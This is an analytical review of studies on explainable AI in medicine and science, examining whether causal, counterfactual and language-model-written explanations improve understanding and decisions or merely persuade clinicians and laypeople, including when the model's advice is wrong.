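An explanation may suggest a fact about the world without establishing it. Oh defends using explanations this way, citing a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally concentrated on insulin-producing beta cells, but the best network focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells lay closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

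Oh calls these results genuine contributions to understanding the disease. They go beyond describing the network, because the researchers measured the tissue. But the measurements do not show whether nearby fat cells contribute to diabetes or appear because of it. In a later paper with Jin, Oh is stricter and accepts such findings only as candidate hypotheses, and only when outside evidence supports them.

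Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, suggests looking for cases where the model outperforms people and relies on different data than experts would expect. Scientists can then investigate the difference. If the data match expectations instead, they have some reason to trust the model. Mengaldo warns that the model may have found only a spurious correlation, which would mislead researchers. The proposal also requires explanations that can contradict what experts expect. If Klein and colleagues had restricted their explanations to beta cells, they would have had nothing new to test.

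### Is accuracy enough for today's patient?

In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually a good enough reason for a doctor to act when treating a current patient, and that causal explanations mainly help future patients by improving medical knowledge.

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge draws a similar line between medical practice and science. Doctors ultimately want reliable methods that save lives, whereas scientists want to understand the phenomenon. Boge describes a conference where attendees imagined needing cancer surgery and chose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot that nobody could question but that had only a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Boge thinks explanations can help in such cases by making patients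 more willing to accept the safer method.

The argument from accuracy is strong if the accuracy figure applies to the patient being treated, but it is often unclear whether it does. Pierce and colleagues themselves point out that prediction models for acute kidney injury have used 44 different definitions of the condition. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses can't tell what the model is accurate at predicting. Accuracy can also depend on the hospital, as with the COVID-19 networks, which became less accurate at new hospitals.

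Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. The pneumonia model's low scores for patients with asthma were accurate as long as the hospital sent those patients to intensive care. If doctors had relied on the scores and sent these patients to an ordinary ward, more of them would probably have died. The hospital would need to know why the scores were low before using them to decide who received intensive care.

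## Do causal explanations improve understanding and decisions?

An explanation improves someone's understanding of a model if it helps them do something better, such as predicting the model's output for a new case, choosing an action, or noticing when the model is wrong. The feeling of understanding is much weaker evidence. People often think they know how a zipper works, for example, but rate their knowledge lower once they have to explain it. High ratings for an explanation therefore don't show that anybody learned from it.

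The source of the causal content also matters. Some researchers show people a causal graph, which may or may not come from a specialist, while others only add the word "because" to a sentence about the model's inputs.

### Exploring a model through its graph

A causal graph should be most helpful when the model is itself a causal graph. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) describes a program that uses such a model. A developer draws the graph with the help of an algorithm such as PC, and the program estimates the strength of each arrow and uses these strengths to make predictions. Users can change each variable with a dial and see how the others change. When a user sets a variable, the arrows leading into it fade. For example, once a user sets the property tax in a model of house prices, a change in local industry can no longer affect prices through the tax.

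Three experts, all machine learning researchers, tried the program while thinking aloud. They could choose housing or diabetes as the subject but specialized in neither. They praised the program and recommended warning ordinary users that the relationship shown by an arrow might hold only for a particular task. Hoque and Mueller did not test what the experts had learned.

The researchers tested 18 people with no expertise in machine learning. Each participant used a simplified version of the program for one dataset and SHAP charts for the other. A causal model made the predictions in both cases. In one task, based on an old dataset from Boston, participants started with an ideal neighbourhood where houses cost $35,000 and had to lower the price to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible.

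With the causal graph, participants made an average of 3.0 changes to variables that could not affect the outcome, compared with 5.7 with SHAP. They made 10.2 changes in total with the graph and 12.7 with SHAP, but neither this difference nor the difference in time was statistically significant. Excluding the useless changes, participants made about seven in each condition. The graph saved people some wasted effort, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them choose better changes.

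SHAP gave the useless variables a score of zero, yet participants still changed them, partly because they suspected indirect effects. That suspicion was sensible, and the fading arrows resolved it. This improved participants' understanding of the model, but only narrowly, because the arrows came close to showing the answer. The graph was also certain to be faithful because it was the model itself, whereas a graph added to a neural network afterwards might not be.

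Prashan Madumal and colleagues studied a case closer to that in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). Their agent learned to play StarCraft II, a strategy game, by trial and error. The researchers supplied a causal graph of the game, and a program learned the equations while the agent trained. In a study, 120 people watched the agent play, received explanations and predicted what it would do next. Explanations from the causal model led to better predictions than the alternatives did. But the researchers knew how the game worked, so they could draw its graph with far more confidence than a doctor could draw one for sepsis.

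### When causal information makes decisions worse

Causal information can also do harm. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) gave people either a graph of the kind a causal discovery algorithm might produce or the same information as text, then asked them to make an everyday decision. The experiments included no predictive model to explain, so they test only whether people choose better actions.

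In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less television. Among people given no extra information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The share was 82.7% among people who read a causal text and 80.1% among those who saw a graph.

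The next experiment was about a man with type 2 diabetes who was about to meet friends for hamburgers. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, because this addressed two causes of high blood sugar. Zheng and colleagues later repeated both experiments with new participants and added questions about retirement savings and preventing diabetes. The table shows the share of correct answers.

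| Decision | Participants | No causal information | Causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | General public | 89% | 80% (graph) |
| The same, repeated | General public | 89% | 77% (graph) |
| Managing diabetes | People without diabetes | 70% | 87% (graph) |
| The same, repeated | People without diabetes | 67% | 87% (graph) |
| Managing diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 62% | 50% (graph) |
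| Making savings less risky | General public | 70% | 58% (graph or text) |
| Preventing diabetes | People without diabetes | 69% | 66% (graph or text) |
| Preventing diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 100% | 42% (graph or text) |

Confidence followed the same pattern. The graph reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about managing the disease from 42% to 69%.

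Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information can help people in unfamiliar domains but mislead them in domains where they already have experience or beliefs. The evidence for harm in familiar domains is fairly strong, since it appeared with two different questions and again when one of them was repeated. The evidence for help in unfamiliar domains is weaker. It comes from one question, asked twice. The graph for that question listed the two causes, and only one answer addressed both. On the question about preventing diabetes, people without the disease showed no significant benefit.

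The results for people with diabetes are weaker still. Only 23 took part in the first diabetes experiment, and the fall from 62% (8 correct answers out of 13) to 50% (5 out of 10) could easily be chance. The later fall from 100% to 42% was statistically significant, but it involved only 19 people, and Zheng and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

The participants could read causal graphs. They answered 81% of questions correctly when the graphs described invented systems of conveyor belts, robots and telepathic aliens. Experienced people did not seem to skip the graphs, since they spent as long on the questions as everyone else. Zheng and colleagues suspect that people struggle to combine a new graph with what they already believe.

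The graph may also have changed how people understood the question. The graph about weight showed both exercise and diet as causes, which could have made the weekend walk look more attractive. The share of people who chose the walk rose from 9% to 14.5%.

### Partial agreement with existing beliefs

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to write down their reasoning to find out what goes wrong. Each person answered four questions about weight, savings and diabetes, each randomly shown with a causal graph, a causal text or neither. The study replicated the earlier result. People answered 61.6% of questions correctly without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a graph.

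Without the extra information, people who drew on prior knowledge, experience or how easy an action would be tended to answer correctly. Among people given a graph, the same kinds of reasoning no longer predicted a correct answer. Among those who read a text, people tended to do worse when the information partly matched their beliefs and better when it didn't match at all. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people can accept information that fits their beliefs and ignore information that contradicts them, but have trouble reconciling the two.

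This explanation is plausible but tentative. The partial match predicted worse answers for text but not for graphs. People who cited the information they had received did worse in one analysis of the texts, whereas those who said they had relied on it alone did better in an analysis of the graphs. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not measure whether people's beliefs were true.

Some of the designated answers are debatable too. One question was how a man with high blood pressure could best reduce his risk of diabetes, and the designated answer was to take medication for his blood pressure. A doctor who knows that some of these drugs can raise the risk of diabetes might choose a different answer, and would be marked wrong because of knowledge that wasn't in the graph.

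### What this means for experts

None of these experiments tested doctors or other specialists. People with diabetes don't necessarily know how it works, and in Zheng and colleagues' last experiment, people who thought they knew more than others about managing diabetes scored slightly lower on a test of the subject. Actual knowledge did help people answer the savings question, and there was no clear sign that causal information cancelled this advantage. These results therefore don't show that a causal graph would mislead a kidney specialist as often as it misled the public.

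But if partial conflict is the cause, specialists may be especially likely to experience it because they have detailed causal beliefs. Suppose a sepsis tool shows a graph with an arrow from infection to low blood pressure and no mention of bleeding. A layperson can accept the graph as shown, but a doctor has to decide whether bleeding is missing because the model ignores it, because the developer wanted a simple picture, or because this patient shows no sign of it. That takes time and attention, and the doctor may reach the wrong conclusion.

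Using the doctor's own graph would avoid the conflict for that doctor, but not for a colleague with different beliefs. An explanation that perfectly matches a doctor's beliefs can also be misleading. The radiologist, for example, would accept that the pneumonia network responds to effusion when it responds to the scanner.

A safer improvement is to show fewer causal paths. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Kleinberg and Marsh, of life choices such as buying a house. People decided better when they saw only the causal paths relevant to the decision, and worse when they saw extra ones. Highlighting the relevant paths in a large graph worked about as well as removing the rest. A hospital could do the same if someone has checked which paths the model uses.

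### "Because" and "if"

Other experiments keep the content the same and change only the wording. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared sentences such as these:

- Causal: Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.
- Counterfactual: Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach.

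In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 decisions by an app, each with an explanation. Half saw an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The rest saw an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle; the cases were the same, but the variables were renamed in technical terms. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

The wording of the explanations made no difference to accuracy, although people rated the counterfactual ones as more helpful. People correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about alcohol and 56% of those about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results are compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding about familiar domains, because everyone in Celar and Byrne's experiment received explanations and the higher score for alcohol may reflect what people already knew.

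In a second experiment, 173 new participants imagined that the data described themselves and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. This time counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions overall. They worked better when it was safe to go ahead, but causal explanations worked better when it was not. Celar and Byrne point out that in both situations the better explanation mentioned the bad outcome. People may remember "over the limit" whether the explanation says "was over the limit" or "would have been over the limit".

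In two further experiments, the app was always wrong. People agreed with it less often about alcohol than about chemicals, and found its explanations about alcohol less helpful. Celar and Byrne counted agreement with the app as accuracy, so the lower score for alcohol partly reflects people correctly recognizing wrong decisions. People with some knowledge of drinking could tell that the decisions were absurd, while those judging unfamiliar chemicals had little chance of noticing.

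The explanations in all four experiments were causal only in their wording. Participants saw no causal graph, and no specialist supplied one. The experiments also had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether either kind of explanation helps. An earlier experiment by Warren and colleagues, on blood alcohol, included a comparison group. Participants predicted 59.0% of new cases correctly with a plain description, 61.4% with causal explanations and 63.6% with counterfactual ones. The gains are small, and Celar and Byrne describe the improvement over plain descriptions only as a trend.

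### Can AI models replace the participants?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and most developers of explanation methods don't run them. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations in explainable AI, fewer than 20% of which tested how users understood the explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposed using multimodal models, which are language models that can also read images, in place of human participants.

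They adapted five human studies for 14 models and asked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They didn't expect the scores themselves to match. A ranking can survive even if a model is always too generous, just as two faulty thermometers can agree about which room is warmer. It survives if

|error<sub>A</sub> − error<sub>B</sub>| < |human<sub>A</sub> − human<sub>B</sub>|

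Each error is the gap between the model's average score and the human average for explanation A or B. The closer the two human averages are, the more easily the models can rank the explanations in the wrong order.

One of the five was Warren and colleagues' experiment on blood alcohol. The formula for blood alcohol is well known, so the researchers replaced the data with anonymous variables and random relationships that the models could not have memorised. Each model saw examples with one type of explanation and answered 300 new questions. Eight of the 14 models produced the same order as people, with counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and no explanation last, compared with about one in six expected by chance.

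It is less impressive as a test of causal explanations. Celar and Byrne report that causal and counterfactual explanations improved people's accuracy equally in Warren and colleagues' study, and they found no difference in their own first experiment. The models that matched the order "exactly" may therefore have reproduced a difference that isn't real. In the adapted version, the "causal" explanation gave one variable's importance score, while the counterfactual gave the change that would reverse the decision. The models may have done better with counterfactuals only because these contained more information.

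Across all five studies, the average rank correlation between AI models and people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study most relevant to specialists involved 70 healthcare professionals, who used explanations to improve a model's training data. They did best with a dashboard that combined information about the data and the model. Twelve of the 14 AI models agreed somewhat with the human ranking and two tended the opposite way, but most of the estimates were very uncertain.

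Kenny and colleagues recommend this method as a supplement to human studies. It could help a developer drop an obviously poor explanation before recruiting participants. But hospitals can't yet use it to predict how their doctors would react to a causal graph. Zheng and colleagues' results depended on people's existing beliefs, and anonymous variables remove those beliefs from the test.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

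The largest of these experiments with specialists used explanations that a language model wrote in ordinary prose. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported on 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 real cases, making 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model:

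- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who worked alone, by 12.2 percentage points. They were also right more often than those who saw only the diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and those who saw the list, by 9.7 points. Neither of those two groups did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone.

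Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first choice. Spitzer and colleagues separately analysed the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the groups with advice scored 90% with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. A second analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still found an advantage for the reasoning. The cases excluded from the first analysis were also the ones in which the format could have made the most difference, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

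The step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at catching errors than no explanation did. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 30% of answers followed the step-by-step advice, while 80% followed the list's first choice. Radiologists who received only a diagnosis followed it 31% of the time in the same situation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, which is plausible in comparison with the list but not with the diagnosis alone.

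This experiment did not use a causal graph or the radiologists' own causal knowledge. The written explanations may mention causes of disease, but they do not necessarily describe how GPT-4 reached its answer. The results measure how well doctors diagnose patients with the help of these explanations, so they are not evidence that the doctors understood the model.

### Specialists' causal knowledge in use

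In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) came closer to using such knowledge. They built a model to distinguish three causes of sudden loss of consciousness: epileptic seizures, fainting, and seizures with a psychological origin. It was a network with arrows from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. Eight doctors from two German epilepsy centres read ten real cases and three explanations of each diagnosis. One explanation named two features that supported the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives.

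The explanations made little use of the arrows. LIME and a standard counterfactual program chose the features, and the researchers put the results into ready-made sentences. If LIME's top features were not on a list approved by medical experts, the researchers replaced them with less important features from the list. This made the explanations more familiar to doctors but could have made them less faithful to the model.

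The doctors preferred the simple list of supporting features, but the study measured only their opinions. They made their own diagnoses before seeing any explanation, and all of them were right in eight of the ten cases, so there was little room for improvement. Most said they would not use similar explanations with a colleague. In interviews, they asked how certain the model was and wanted more detail for difficult cases than for easy ones. In their own explanations, they often described a case as typical of a disease, which none of the three formats could express.

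In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) made more direct use of specialists' knowledge. They studied French breadmaking with three modellers and an agricultural researcher who had more than ten years' experience of the process. Their data contained 27 measurements, such as dough stickiness, from 287 observations. Experts had divided breadmaking into six stages, from kneading to analysis of the finished loaf, and the algorithm that learned the graph from the data could not draw an arrow from a later stage to an earlier one.

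Users could add or remove arrows, estimate the effect of an intervention, and ask a chat assistant based on ChatGPT to explain the results. The assistant was useful for keeping track of tests and summarising them, but its answers were too long and its comments about breadmaking were often unhelpful. In one example, a statistical test showed that a loaf's colour and thickness were still related among loaves of equal crispiness. The assistant warned that adjusting the process to change the colour might also affect the thickness. That may be true of some adjustments, but a baker would need the arrows to tell which ones, because the test can't show this.

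Twitchell and colleagues collected comments in three sessions of about an hour each and did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved. The participants had already suggested what to measure, because they wanted help finding the cause of bad results, such as dough that won't hold its shape during kneading. The researchers could give bakers several faulty batches with known causes and test whether bakers who have the graph identify the causes more often than bakers who don't.

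## Do explanations convince experts even when they are wrong?

An explanation informs people if it helps them tell a model's right advice from its wrong advice. If it only makes them accept more of both, it persuades them without informing them. This can lead to overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital tries out two kinds of explanation:

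| What doctors see | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 80% | 40% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 55% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 25% |

Doctors might rate both explanations as equally trustworthy. Average accuracy can also be misleading. If the model is right nine times out of ten, doctors' accuracy rises from 78% to 85.5% with the persuasive explanation and to 88.5% with the informative one. This assumes that doctors are correct exactly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice. The persuasive explanation raises accuracy because most of the advice is right, even though doctors catch fewer of the model's errors.

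### Feeling that one understands

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their knowledge of devices such as zippers, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their understanding of various devices lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of them work. Ratings also fell for natural phenomena, but not for procedures such as baking cookies or for the plots of films, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

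Later studies found the illusion for public policies too. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that after people tried to explain how a policy works, they rated their understanding of it lower and their opinions of it became more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021, people's ratings of their understanding fell again, but their opinions did not become more moderate. The evidence for the illusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that exposing it changes people's opinions.

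Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They showed SHAP explanations of single predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants thought they understood how the model worked overall, but became less sure when tested. Doctors may not understand the model any better than these participants did, even though they know more about medicine.

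Irrelevant information can also make an explanation more satisfying. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the phenomenon. Half of the explanations also mentioned the brain without adding anything to the logic. The readers were 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts.

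The untrained readers and the students found bad explanations much more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. The experts did not, and they even rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The students were still swayed after one course, so it may take a lot of training to resist the effect.

One objection was that the explanations with neuroscience were longer. Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins addressed this in 2015 and found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. Another study by the same three researchers found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation referred to a more fundamental science, such as when a biology explanation mentioned chemistry. Mechanistic explanations often refer to a more fundamental science for good reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether readers value the mechanism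 or only the reference to it. All these experiments measured satisfaction with short texts, so they don't show that anyone made a worse decision.

### SHAP with a clinical interpretation

The closest test of adding expert knowledge to a model's output appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. It compared three displays: a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. The participants were 63 clinicians, of whom 43 were residents, 9 were fellows and 11 were faculty. These are their average scores:

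| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Weight of advice measures how much someone accepts advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. A doctor who plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 6 and then orders 5 has a weight of advice of 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation. The result is the same whether the patient needed 6 units or 2, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct.

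None of these four measures compares the clinicians' decisions with a correct answer, and the results don't separate right advice from wrong advice. They show that the interpretation made the advice more persuasive, but not whether the interpretation was informative. The experiment also had no display with an irrelevant interpretation of the same length, which would have shown whether the medical content mattered.

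Seniority did not make clinicians harder to influence. Faculty members gave the result a weight of only 0.34 when they saw it alone, but 0.73 when they also saw the interpretation, the same as the residents. The weight surgical staff gave it rose much less, from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be chance. These groups were small, and moving towards the advice was a mistake only if the advice was wrong.

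Clinicians may accept such explanations partly because they match clinical experience. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, many participants liked SHAP for this reason. One clinician had expected a certain blood marker to matter most and said of the SHAP chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A model can rank the expected marker first and still be wrong about the patient. The match is even weaker evidence that the model is right if the developer shaped the explanation to fit experts' knowledge.

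Explanations in a specialist's own terms can still be useful. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system whose explanations closely resembled those of dermatologists and increased the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, compared with AI that gave no explanation. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The average gain is small, and it doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or only followed more of its right answers.

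### Laypeople judging moles

A much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint), measured what happens when the advice is wrong. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

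In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI model gave everyone ten right answers and two wrong ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

- the prediction and the model's confidence
- a heatmap of the regions that contributed to the prediction
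- similar images with the same label as the prediction
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images

Overall, AI assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. This average hides large losses on the photographs where the AI was wrong:

| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
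| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Since there were only two possible answers, these figures also show how often people agreed with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. It therefore persuaded people without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. The extra loss of accuracy on wrong predictions was only just statistically significant.

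The written explanations did best on average because the AI was right five times out of six. If people relied in the same way on a model that was right only about 61% of the time, the gains and losses would cancel out. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, likewise says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong predictions hurt people more than right ones helped, and that the overall gain depended on a very good model.

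GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support the model's prediction, so they did not report what had led the model to it. When the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was somewhat irregular. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it applied a real medical criterion to an ambiguous feature, which a layperson would find hard to challenge.

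Three dermatologists also graded the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with written explanations did better than those with heatmaps by 11.7 points and better than those with similar images by 9.2 points. This comparison supports the conclusion that poor text convinced people more than poor pictures did. Zewe goes further than the comparison supports in reporting that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers didn't assign good and poor explanations at random, so the photographs with poor ones may have differed in other ways.

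### Doctors and wrong advice

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with 34 skin conditions in the pool. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

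The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor might have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, which would be overreliance but would not change accuracy. The doctors also made limited use of correct advice. The AI was right in eight out of ten cases of the four main diseases, but the doctors' first choice was right in only a third. They may have been cautious about all its advice rather than recognising its mistakes.

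The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to see how training mattered. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI describes clinical experience as a firewall. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for others the explanation may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, but students and physicians also differ in ways other than experience.

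The study's measure of deference is also flawed because it can include people who ignore the AI completely. It counts people as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, but someone can meet this definition by finding the other cases too hard. A doctor with an accuracy of 11.5% would get two cases where the AI was wrong incorrect about 78% of the time (0.885²) without any influence from the AI. Less skilled people will therefore tend to count as deferential, which weakens the finding that the most deferential participants were also the least accurate without help.

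The same problem affects the results on timing. Some participants saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, and others saw it afterwards. With written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Asking doctors for a diagnosis first is still sensible, because it records what they thought before the advice could influence them.

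Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that doctors do best without explanations. Physicians who read the explanations were also better at judging when their own diagnoses were right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI.

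Other evidence suggests that doctors do follow wrong advice. In experiments from 2026, a group of 223 physicians kept to wrong AI classifications even though data on patients' outcomes contradicted those classifications. In a thesis on a tool that advised whether to admit COVID-19 patients to hospital, Orlowska found that clinicians followed the advice 86% of the time, although only half of the cases were correctly classified. If half of the advice was wrong, the clinicians must have followed at least 72% of the wrong advice, even if they followed all of the right advice.

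*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) gave three experienced doctors a language model's explanations of how patients' complaints related to their diagnoses. The explanations made the doctors significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained possible errors. Because the study involved only three doctors, it is weak evidence of a risk.

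### Narratives as trust cues

Developers increasingly use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives help with decisions. Language models made all 2,730 judgements in the study, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

The narratives explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote them and also acted as the judges. All the judges in the comparisons below received the forecasting model's inputs and SHAP values, but only some also received a narrative.

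| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the size of a forecast's error | 42% | 39% |
| Predicting how the forecast changes with an input | 53% | 58% |
| Judging a new forecast after studying five examples | 36% | 41% |
| Recognising a reliable forecast | 95% | 98% |
| Recognising an unreliable forecast | 30% | 15% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. To create the unreliable forecasts, the researchers altered the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. They then ran the forecasting model on the false data and had the language models describe the new SHAP values.

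These narratives could therefore be faithful to the forecasting model and still mislead the judges. The model did base its forecast on the altered numbers, and a fluent account of them made the forecast seem reasonable. With the narratives, the share of reliable forecasts that judges called reliable rose from 95% to 98%, and the share of unreliable forecasts they called reliable rose from 70% to 85%. A separate warning about unusual inputs, which Lukassen and colleagues recommend, would address this problem more directly than a better narrative.

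The researchers also tested whether a narrative's content matters by giving some judges a narrative written for a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text increased confidence, whatever the text said. This fits the data, but the increases were tiny, and the one for the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers expect people to be even more susceptible to fluent text than these judges, but nobody has yet tested this with these narratives.

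### What people prefer

A clinical scenario study, summarised in *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Celar and Byrne's first experiment showed that such a preference does not necessarily mean the explanations help.

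Preferences also depend on what is being explained. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Balint Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, then had a larger group rate the explanations. The raters scored explanations that gave a purpose higher than counterfactual ones. "The car slowed down to let a pedestrian cross" is easy to understand and often accurate enough, but it would sound just as good if the software had braked because of a shadow. An engineer looking for the fault would need to know about the shadow.

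### A test that separates persuading from informing

Researchers can separate the two effects by combining right and wrong advice with sound and unsound explanations. Here, a sound explanation is one that is faithful to the model. Suppose a pneumonia network responds both to fluid around the lungs and to the type of scanner:

| Advice | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the patient has pneumonia, and fluid raised the score | Names the fluid | Names the scanner |
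| Wrong: the patient is healthy, and the scanner raised the score | Names the scanner | Names the fluid |

If sound explanations inform radiologists, those who see them will accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often than colleagues who see only the prediction. If radiologists accept the advice whenever the explanation mentions fluid, without checking the X-ray, they are judging the advice by how plausible the explanation sounds. In the bottom right cell, this would lead them to diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient.

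The researchers should assign the explanations at random and include a group that sees only the prediction. They should also record each radiologist's diagnosis before and after the advice, to detect changes from one wrong answer to another. Measuring trust as well as accuracy would show whether trust rises only when the advice is correct.

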